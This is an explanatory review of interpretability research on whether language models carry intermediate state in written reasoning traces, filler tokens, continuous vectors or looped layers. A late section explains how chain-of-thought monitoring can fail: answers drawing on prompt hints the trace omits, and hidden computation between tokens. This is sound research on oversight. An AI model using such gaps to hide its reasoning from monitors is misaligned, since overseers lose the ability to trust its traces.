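Direct answers become less accurate as the number of records rises. Even in passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy falls from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

The trace can help less in longer passages. With five records, it raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B from 36.7% to 100% at 1,000 tokens, but only from 33.3% to 43.3% at 20,000. In one extreme case, with a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 when it answered directly but only 14 times when it wrote a trace. In 12 of the 16 failures with a trace, the model reached the limit of 4,096 output tokens, usually while repeating phrases. That run did not use YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. In another run, which did use YaRN, average accuracy was higher with the trace at every length.

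A simple formula describes how errors build up over a trace. If each of N steps fails independently with probability g, the chance of a correct count is

(1 - g)^N

With g = 0.02, this gives 0.98^5, or about 90%, for five records and 0.98^20, or about 67%, for twenty. A version with an extra term for failures unrelated to the count predicted median accuracy at counts left out of the fit, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. But g is estimated from final answers, so it also includes errors from repetition and truncated output. The good fit doesn't show that 2% of lookups fail or that failures are independent.

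For direct answers, Shan and colleagues instead assume a noisy estimate whose error grows in proportion to the count. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the count, for example, the estimate rounds to the right number 90% of the time for three records, 38% for ten and 20% for twenty. This model fits less well, with a typical error of 15.2 points.

### Broad and targeted retrieval

The internal analysis covers Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with passages of about 10,000 tokens. When these models answer directly, certain heads at the last token before the answer spread their attention over all the records. Shan and colleagues call this broad retrieval. They measure its breadth as the effective number of records a head attends to divided by the total number of records, so a head that gives every record the same weight scores 100%. The average was 81% for 32 selected heads in Qwen and 80% for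 six in Gemma.

When the models write a trace, other heads attend mainly to the record they are about to list. The targeted retrieval score measures this:

T_h(k) = sum of A_h(q_k, s) over all tokens s in record k

Here q_k is the position just before the trace names record k, and A_h(q_k, s) is the attention weight of head h from that position to token s. If a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the city and 0.2 on the rest of the record, its score is 0.7.

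In one example, of the attention a Qwen head gave to records, 92%, 89% and 90% went to the next record at three successive steps. These percentages exclude attention to the rest of the text, so the next record's share of the head's total attention can be lower.

For a record, T_h is the attention weight on the next input, as a_t is for the second head of the iteration head. But the head that T_h measures can't find its target in the same way. The iteration head computes t and attends to position t. In the counting task, the records are at random places in the passage, so a model that needs the third record can't get its position from the number 3.

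The model could instead match the number 3 to some sign in the passage that a record is the third. It could also find the last listed city in the passage and move to the next record, much like a hop in the k-hop task. The attention scores don't distinguish these methods. Qwen's scores come from traces in which a written number comes directly before the city, so the model can read the step number from its own text, like the one-block model whose state tokens contain the step number.

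### How distinct the running count is

Shan and colleagues also tested how clearly hidden activations separate one running count from the next. For direct answers, they took the activations at the end of each record in the passage, and for traces, at the end of each listed item. They reduced these activations to 16 dimensions and assigned each to the count with the nearest average, a method that would be right 10% of the time by chance.

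| Test | Direct answer | With trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, ten records, selected numbered traces | 46% | 98% |
| Qwen, one to ten records, no selection for correctness | 46% | 58.9% |
| Gemma, one to ten records, no selection for correctness | 40% | 71.8% |

The 98% comes from 30 inputs whose traces were complete, correct and numbered in one format, which the researchers chose after looking at the data. The number in the trace also appears a few tokens before the position they tested, so the activations may partly reflect what the model has just written. The second and third rows are fairer comparisons, and in Qwen they show a difference of only 13 points.

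A linear probe can predict a count from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that count. When the models answered directly, a probe predicted the running count at each record with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. Shan and colleagues then shifted the activations at the last record along a direction fitted in a similar way, using ten prompts with three records. Gemma's answers never changed. In Qwen, shifts meant to raise the count lowered six of the seven answers that changed.

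### Interventions on the trace

To test whether the targeted heads matter, Shan and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero from one step of the trace onward. As a control, they removed equally many random heads from the same blocks. The table gives the increase in failures, in percentage points, over ten test cases per model:

| Heads removed | Next record wrong | Final count wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
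| Qwen, 128 targeted | 60 | 100 |
| Qwen, 128 random | 10 | 36.7 |
| Gemma, 6 targeted | 80 | 100 |
| Gemma, 6 random | 6.7 | 56.7 |

The first column is better evidence about retrieval than the final count. The heads stayed off for the rest of the generation, so a wrong final count could also result from general damage. Even turning off random heads caused many such errors.

In Qwen, many heads share this job. The model still named the next record at least nine times out of ten with 64 targeted heads removed, and four times out of ten with 128 removed. Gemma answered correctly only one time in ten after a single head was removed. In examples the researchers inspected, removing a few heads from Qwen sometimes made heads in later blocks attend more to the next record, as backups would, but they didn't test whether these heads preserve accuracy. Qwen's redundancy fits the weak effects that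 Zhang and colleagues found when they patched single heads.

Shan and colleagues next tested how the model keeps track of its progress through the list. They used traces without item numbers, so the model could not read off how many records it had listed. After the model listed record 5, for example, they replaced the activations over that item with those from item 6, then let the model continue. If the activations mark its progress, the model should skip record 6 and name record 7.

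Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers put back the item's own activations, Qwen never skipped and Gemma skipped in 2 trials. After a skip, Qwen went on to the following record in all 24 cases and Gemma in 20 of 21. Replacing a later item with an earlier one made Qwen repeat a record in 29 of 30 trials and Gemma in 22 of 30. Gemma then usually carried on correctly, but Qwen did so in only 5 of 29 cases.

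These results show that activations in the trace steer the next lookup, but not that they contain a counter, because the replaced item also carries its city and score. If item 6 is Beijing, a model could also name record 7 by finding Beijing in the passage and moving to the next record, without keeping count. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their patch transfers content and progress together. Patching only the last token, or the last four, had less effect.

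The final answer depends mostly on the trace. Once the trace was complete, zeroing all activations at the original records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Zeroing the trace reduced it to 1% and 15%. In another test, the researchers replaced the activations just before the answer with those from a prompt with a different count. At the last block, this transferred the other count in 39 of 40 cases for Qwen and 36 of 40 for Gemma. This high rate is unsurprising, because the copied vector is almost the answer itself that late in the network.

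### Unnumbered lists and other tasks

The pattern held when Shan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode and told them to list each record after a dash and then give the total. Qwen produced a perfect list and total for 297 of 300 inputs, and Gemma did so for 229. The lists contained the records' scores but no item numbers, so the models had to get the count from the list as a whole or from hidden activations.

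Removing the targeted heads raised next-record failures by 50 points in Qwen and 100 in Gemma. Moving activations forward by one item caused the expected skip in 25 and 21 of 30 trials, compared with none in the controls. Here the passage still contributed something to the total:

| Activations set to zero | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 79% |
| Records in the passage | 91% | 62% |
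| Written list | 12% | 30% |

Traces also helped in two related tasks with ten records per passage. Accuracy at retrieving the k-th record rose from 13% to 98% in Qwen and from 26% to 78% in Gemma. Accuracy at counting only the cities or only the flowers rose from 32% to 96% in Qwen and from 30% to 62% in Gemma. In the retrieval task, Qwen named the correct next city in 10.9% of cases after the removal of 128 targeted heads, compared with 98.1% after the removal of random heads.

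### Small models and the order of learning

Pretrained models don't show how such heads form, so Shan and colleagues also trained two transformers from scratch, each with four blocks of eight heads. The input names three characters and then gives 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare, and the model has to count how often the three occur. One model answers directly, while the other first copies every match in order, without numbers. After 10,000 training steps, the model that answers directly was 21% accurate, and the one that copies the matches first was 95% accurate.

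The direct model developed broad retrieval in its first block, and the model with a trace developed targeted retrieval in its last. In that model, the parts that use the written list formed before the part that fetches characters for it. At step 400, one head already put an average of 27% of its attention on the separator just before each listed character, while no targeted retrieval score exceeded 0.6%. When the researchers supplied a correct list, they could read the total from the model's activations every time. The model got only 2% of lists and 12% of totals right when it wrote the list itself.

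This order makes sense because training always supplies correct lists, so the model can learn to get the total from a list long before it can write a correct one itself. The order is also relevant to whether a circuit with several parts can form in stages, which the training proofs don't settle, though the parts here differ from those of the iteration head. Each model was trained only once, so the order could vary between runs.

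Removing the eight strongest targeted heads reduced accuracy on the next character to 68%, not far below the 77% left after removing random heads. Removing the head that attended most to separators had a clearer effect, cutting accuracy on the total from 95% to 45%, while removing other heads in the same block left it at 79–94%.

The trained model didn't represent its running count very distinctly. The nearest-average test identified the count at most 34% of the time in any block, even though the model's totals were nearly always right. Accurate counting with a trace therefore doesn't always require compact counting activations.

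### Tracking objects without writing

Counting gives the same total in any order, but in many real tasks each change depends on what happened before. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied language models using texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, then describes objects being added, removed or moved. It ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model must complete without writing any intermediate states.

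If the model kept track of the contents of all the boxes as it read, its activations at the end should encode where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B to test this. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes predicted each object's location correctly less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 90% accuracy, with chance at 50%.

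The model also didn't seem to work through the changes in order across successive transformer blocks, since the probes never recovered the queried box's previous contents at an earlier block than its final contents. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel, only after the question appears. Linear probes can miss information stored in another form, so these results alone don't rule out that the model keeps a full record of the boxes.

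The errors they predicted from the model's handling of removals are stronger evidence. The model seems to mark a removed object as gone, whichever box it was in. Erasing this mark at the object's token made the model name the object again, while erasing it at the box number had no such effect. In the original test set no object appears in two boxes, so the shortcut gives correct answers. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote new cases in which it should fail. The table shows how often the object wrongly disappeared:

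| Case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text removes the object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the object, and text removes it from one | 56% | 27% |
| Text removes the object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the mark repaired 66% of the failures in the first case and 73% in the second, but only 24% in the third, where the model also has to account for the order of events. The larger model almost never failed in the third case, so it must have some way of doing this.

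In the counting study, the activations at each record contain a running count even when the model answers directly. This doesn't necessarily mean the model updates the count step by step, because attention can produce a count by averaging over the text so far, and the number of records also rises with position in the passage. Shifting the count also didn't reliably control the answer. In both studies, a model that writes nothing before its answer appears to gather most of what it needs at the end.

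Other tasks give different results. Pan and colleagues describe research on two-step factual questions in which early blocks identify the intermediate entity and later blocks use it to find the answer. They also describe arithmetic research in which models ignore the order of operations, which is closer to the behaviour with removed objects. Tang and colleagues suspect that the shortcut arises in their task because the text names every object that moves.

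They also suggest, but didn't test, that a chain of thought might help because writing out states would divide the list of operations into shorter stretches. The mark that ties a removal to a particular box becomes harder to read as the list grows.

### Moving activations between runs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, twice on each of 32 simple arithmetic word problems, once with a chain of thought and once with a direct answer. For every token of the written reasoning, they inserted each attention head's output into the direct run, at the position right after "The answer is".

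Inserting one head's output at a time made no meaningful difference. Dura and colleagues therefore grouped the tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group and inserted all their outputs together. This shifted the direct run's predictions toward those of the run with reasoning. Outputs from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random vectors did not reproduce the shift.

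They then removed the selected heads. The table gives the number of problems the model solved when they had ranked heads by how close the predictions came to those of the reasoning run:

| Heads removed | With chain of thought | Direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Selected with real outputs | 0 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Selected with random vectors | 4 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
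| Chosen at random | 12 of 32 | 5 of 32 |

The selected heads clearly matter, but they aren't specific to reasoning. Removing them also hurt direct answers and plain sums, and Dura and colleagues found that the model sometimes lost the answer format or mixed in the example problem. Removing heads selected with random vectors did almost as much damage when the model used a chain of thought, and slightly more when it didn't. The test used 32 problems, so differences of two or four problems are weak evidence.

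The method also doesn't reliably distinguish computation from its result. By the end of the reasoning, the model has often written the answer, so a head's output there may carry the answer into the direct run. That can't explain why outputs from other problems also have an effect, but those outputs might only make the model more likely to produce a number. Dura and colleagues measured the effect only on the answer's first token, and they didn't test other models or vary the number of selected heads.

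### The missing test for an iteration head

None of these three studies shows that a pretrained model has the full iteration head. Targeted retrieval resembles its second head, but Shan and colleagues didn't look for a first head that finds the end of the input, or for an MLP that subtracts positions. They also leave the circuit that updates the count to future work. The models in the box study don't write out any states, and the patching experiment changes only the position of the answer.

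A better test would use a task like parity, with adjacent inputs, one token per state and no written step numbers. Researchers could ask a pretrained model for the running parity of lists of different lengths and look for heads that attend to the next bit. They could then test for position subtraction by swapping in the end position from a longer list, as suggested for the small models.

Such a model might do the subtraction differently, because many language models encode the distance between two tokens instead of giving each position its own vector. A head could then find x_t from the length of the list alone, since x_t is always L places back. In a narrow circuit, getting that length would still take an earlier attention step.

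## Whether the state is in the written token or in hidden activations

Shan and colleagues made models skip records by changing the activations of a written list, but their test couldn't distinguish what a model had written from what it had only computed internally.

A model can pass state to its next step in two ways. One is through the identity of the written token, which enters at the first layer. The other is through the hidden activations at that token's position and at earlier ones. The model caches these as keys and values, which later positions read through attention.

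### A test that separates the channels

Researchers can test whether the state is in the written token or in the hidden activations by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The token must be the last one written, because once the model has processed a token, later positions read only its cached keys and values. Changing the text of an earlier token while keeping the cache would have no effect.

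Take the parity input 1, 0, 1, 1 again, with the model about to write s_3 from position 7. The token there is s_2 = 1. The model computed s_2 one pass earlier, at position 6, so the activations at position 6 may also contain it. A second run, on 1, 1, 1, 1, has the same s_1 and x_3, but its s_2 is 0. Mixing the two runs gives these cases:

| Token at position 7 | Activations at position 6 | s_3 if the token carries the state | s_3 if the activations carry it |
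| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | first run (s_2 = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | first run (s_2 = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | second run (s_2 = 0) | 0 | 1 |

If the model follows the token in both mixed cases, it uses the written state. If it follows the activations, the token is a by-product, and checking the written states doesn't check the state the model uses. Results in between could mean that the model uses both, or that the mismatch disrupts it.

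The two-block circuit can pass its state on only through the token. Wang and colleagues point out that a transformer never caches the output of its top layer. Deeper models can use either the token or hidden activations, as the A5 model of Zhang and colleagues did when it recovered from wrong state tokens.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) reports a test like the one in the third row of the table, in which a language model had to give a number when several were acceptable. The researchers edited an MLP just before the answer. The model still wrote 1 as the first digit but then continued differently. When they swapped the cached keys and values at the edited position in layers 30 to 35, the continuation followed the swap exactly. This is unsurprising, because the two runs differed nowhere else before that digit. But the same digit led to different continuations, so the activations must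 have carried something that the digit didn't. Swapping only the values produced about 54% of the shift, and swapping only the keys about 14%.

### Filler and pause tokens

Filler tokens are a purer case, because the text carries no state at all. A filler is a row of dots or a plain count (1 2 3 4 5) between the question and the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open-weights language models on short problems with and without filler:

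| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | |
| Add two recalled facts | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Last letter of a place or element to be identified | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Filler made of dots, counts or the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, which makes sense because those tokens can't attend to a question that comes after them.

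Filler tokens such as dots give the model more positions to compute in but no more depth. Each dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. This is consistent with experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which models using pause tokens (special tokens that play the same role) failed on long A5 sequences.

Brauer and colleagues review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots in commercial models. Pfau and colleagues got small transformers to use dots, but only with training tailored to the task. Goyal and colleagues found that pause tokens helped when included in pretraining, but had mixed results when added only during fine-tuning. Greenblatt later found gains in newer commercial models without special training.

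Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the dots contain. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum was missing.

They also compared dots with written reasoning on the equations. One problem includes ab = 51 and da = 2ab - 21, and the model has to find 3da - 79, so the chain of values is 51, 102, 81, 243, 164. With written reasoning, each value appeared right before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of depth as when the model answered at once, but spread over more positions. The model seems to use the dots as extra room for its usual single pass rather than to write a hidden derivation.

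The strongest evidence comes from moving cached activations between problems. In each of 500 pairs, the two problems had the same number to add and 100 dots, but a different fact. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the activations at one problem's dots with those from the other, the other problem's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. On the equations, the rank rose from 236 to 15, but the model gave the other problem's answer only 6.4% of the time. So identical dots can carry different values that affect the answer. These values don't fully determine it, and the final position can still attend directly to the question.

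These gains don't extend to every task. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler helped on a variable-counting task, none helped on an arithmetic task, and the effect on multiplication depended on the filler. Filler never matched written reasoning, and some fillers seemed to change the model's general behaviour instead of giving it room to compute. *Think Fast* (2026) found almost no average effect across many benchmarks, though repeating the question helped some models a little. Extra positions may help most on tasks that split into a few clear lookups or calculations, like those Brauer and colleagues chose.

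### Continuous thoughts

A continuous thought goes further by removing the token. The model feeds its final vector straight back in as the next input:

h_t+1 = TF(h_1, …, h_t)

where TF is the whole transformer and h_t is the input at position t. Hao and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 under the name Coconut.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show what such a vector can do that a single token can't. The task gives a list of one-way connections between points, a starting point and two candidates, exactly one of which is reachable from the start. Suppose the connections are r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d, d→e and f→g, and the question is whether r leads to e or g. A model that writes one point at a time has to choose between a and b, and if it chooses a, it reaches a dead end at c. A vector can hold all the points reached so far as a sum of their embeddings:

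| Thought | Points in the sum |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | r |
| 1 | r, a, b |
| 2 | r, a, b, c, d |
| 3 | r, a, b, c, d, e |

Two blocks are enough for each update:

1. A marker token follows each connection in the prompt. In the first block, attention heads copy the connection's source and target into separate parts of the vector at that marker.
2. In the second block, the latest thought attends to every connection whose source is among its points, and fetches the targets.
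3. The residual stream keeps the old points and adds the new ones. The MLP removes weak traces of irrelevant connections and gives the remaining points equal weight.
4. The resulting vector becomes the next input.
5. After the last thought, an answer token compares the sum with the two candidates and picks the one it contains.

The model needs at most D thoughts, where D is the diameter, the largest number of connections on a shortest route between two points. The best known method with written tokens and a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² steps for n points. Nobody has proved that written tokens need that many, so the size of the advantage is still unknown.

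The gain comes from a vector's ability to hold more information than a token. Specifying any subset of 100 points takes 100 bits, while a token that names one of the points carries about 6.6 bits. To store sets without interference between their members, the construction of Zhu and colleagues gives every token in the vocabulary a direction perpendicular to all the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. A model with more tokens than dimensions would have to use overlapping directions.

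In experiments, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts did better than a 12-layer model with written steps. The two-layer model's attention patterns and vectors showed several possible routes at once, although the training data contained only the best route.

Other trained models fit this picture less well. *SCIT* (2026) tested models with continuous thoughts by moving parts of one run into a matched run with a different answer. In models the size of GPT-2, moving the current hidden vector alone had little effect, but moving cached values from the middle and later layers made the second run produce the first run's answer. These models depended mostly on the cache, even though their design feeds a vector back. Values from the exact matching run also worked better than values from problems that shared only the answer or some of the variables, so the cached values didn't simply store one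 intermediate result. In larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, the important layers could shift and the test sometimes failed.

### Passing on both the token and the vector

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the written token and feeds back the top-layer vector with it. If e is the token's embedding and h the previous top-layer vector, the next input is

(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each entry of the transformed vector gets through.

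Wang and colleagues tested whether this makes a state available to the lower layers. Each synthetic prompt fixed a yes-or-no fact early on, continued with irrelevant operations and ended with a colon. The fact was whether a completed count had reached a required one in the first task, and the value of a stored bit in the second. Because every prompt ended with the same token, that token's embedding carried no information about the fact. With ordinary processing, a linear probe on the input to the first block performed near chance. When the model also received the preceding token's top-layer vector at the colon, the probe reached 99.6% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second.

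This shows that the feedback delivers information to the bottom of the stack, but not that the model uses it there. It also doesn't show that the model can track longer chains of updates, because the preceding token's top layer must already have contained the fact. The third task was to give the latest value of one of eight registers that were repeatedly reassigned. A single feedback step helped less when the registers changed more often, and feedback throughout the sequence worked best. But each assignment set a value to 0 or 1, so, unlike in A5, no update depended on the previous state.

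### Moving written steps into the layers

A model can also learn to reach an answer without writing the steps it once wrote. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* proves this for the parity of k secret bits, using the tree of pairs that Kim and Suzuki used for written steps. With k = 16, the tree has 15 results: eight parities of pairs, then four, two and one. Training starts with all 15 written out, then blanks the first eight, then the first 12, then the first 14, leaving the model to produce the final parity from the input alone.

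Each layer learns one level of the tree, so the model needs log2 k layers, which is four for 16 bits and ten for 1,024. Training takes log2 k stages, each with one gradient step and slightly more than n² examples for inputs of n bits. The blank positions that replace the written steps stay in the sequence and act as filler tokens, and the model stores the intermediate parities in the activations there.

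The proof relies heavily on the model's design. Fixed gates assign each layer to one level of the tree, and a special attention mask hides results at the same level or above. Rounding the weights to whole numbers after each update keeps earlier layers from changing. Training only has to find the two correct inputs for each result. In an experiment with 30 input bits, 16 of them secret, a four-layer model of this kind reached 100% accuracy. The error jumped each time more steps went blank, then fell back to nearly zero.

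### A model that searches trees without writing

Training produced a similar division of labour in the model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied in 2024, although nobody had designed it in. Their transformer had six layers with one head each. Its input listed the edges of a tree and a goal, and it had to write the path from the root to the goal. Choosing even the first step requires knowing the whole path, because a wrong branch can't lead to the goal, so the model had to find the path in a single pass. After training on 150,000 random trees, it was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

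The first layer copies each edge's source to the position of its target. Each later layer moves one edge up from the goal, so the six layers can climb five edges. To check this, the researchers swapped a head's output between trees that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. The swaps made little difference in the first four layers. In the last two, they made little difference only when the goal was fewer than five edges away.

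For longer paths, the model also uses the positions of commas, separators and tokens whose content it has already copied elsewhere. At these positions, it climbs the tree from various other nodes before the goal appears in the input. The last layers then join a useful path segment to the main path. These positions work like the dots in the filler experiments, though the model has to compute the segments before the input shows which ones it will need. When it lacks the right segment, it uses a heuristic that favours the current node's children and avoids dead ends.

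### What a written trace can leave out

A written state is necessary for an answer when changing the state changes the answer and the model has no other way to reach that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* tested the first condition on four-digit multiplication. When the researchers replaced one intermediate value, such as a carry of 2 with 4, the final result often changed to match.

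The second condition depends on how much the model can compute in one pass. In principle, six rounds of combining updates in pairs would let a trace omit 63 of every 64 states, even for A5. But the A5 model that Zhang and colleagues trained on incomplete traces made only up to three updates at a time.

Even a trace that the model needs can be incomplete, because the answer may also draw on the prompt directly. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) measures this direct influence by changing the prompt while keeping both the written steps and their cached activations. If the model processed the same words again after the new prompt, the change could enter their activations, so it processes only the last token before the answer. If the answer still changes, the influence must have bypassed the written steps. For example, a model could need its trace to do a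 calculation and still use a hint from the prompt that the trace never mentions.

Looped models do more computation between written tokens by running the same blocks several times before writing each one. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight of these models. In six, the first iteration settled 76–89% of the tokens in the answer. Only Huginn settled tokens gradually, with 33% settled in the first iteration and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations. In every model, the pattern was nearly the same on harder maths problems.

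This suggests that most loops do less hidden reasoning than their design allows. But many tokens in a written solution are easy to predict, so the average could hide long computations at a few important ones. The measure also covers only the next token, and later iterations could compute something that affects only later tokens, as in the experiment with the unchanged digit. Olszowiec and colleagues found that extra iterations could make predictions worse. The basic Ouro models, trained with four iterations, predicted the prompt's tokens best after three or four.

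Information missing from a trace may still be recoverable. In an ordinary transformer, the text determines the activations, so anyone with the model's weights can recompute them. Brauer and colleagues did this for filler tokens and gave another language model the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest. That model identified the correct intermediate values in 82–94% of cases, on tasks chosen to have clear intermediate values.

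Feedback between tokens makes this harder. Wang and colleagues warn that their design adds unwritten computation between reasoning steps, and in some settings it also shortened the written reasoning. Processing the finished text in the ordinary way no longer reproduces the original activations, because the activations at each step also depended on a vector from the step before. Repeated passes over the text can recover them approximately. On four reasoning traces averaging 420 tokens, three passes brought the cached keys and values to within about 1.2% of the originals.
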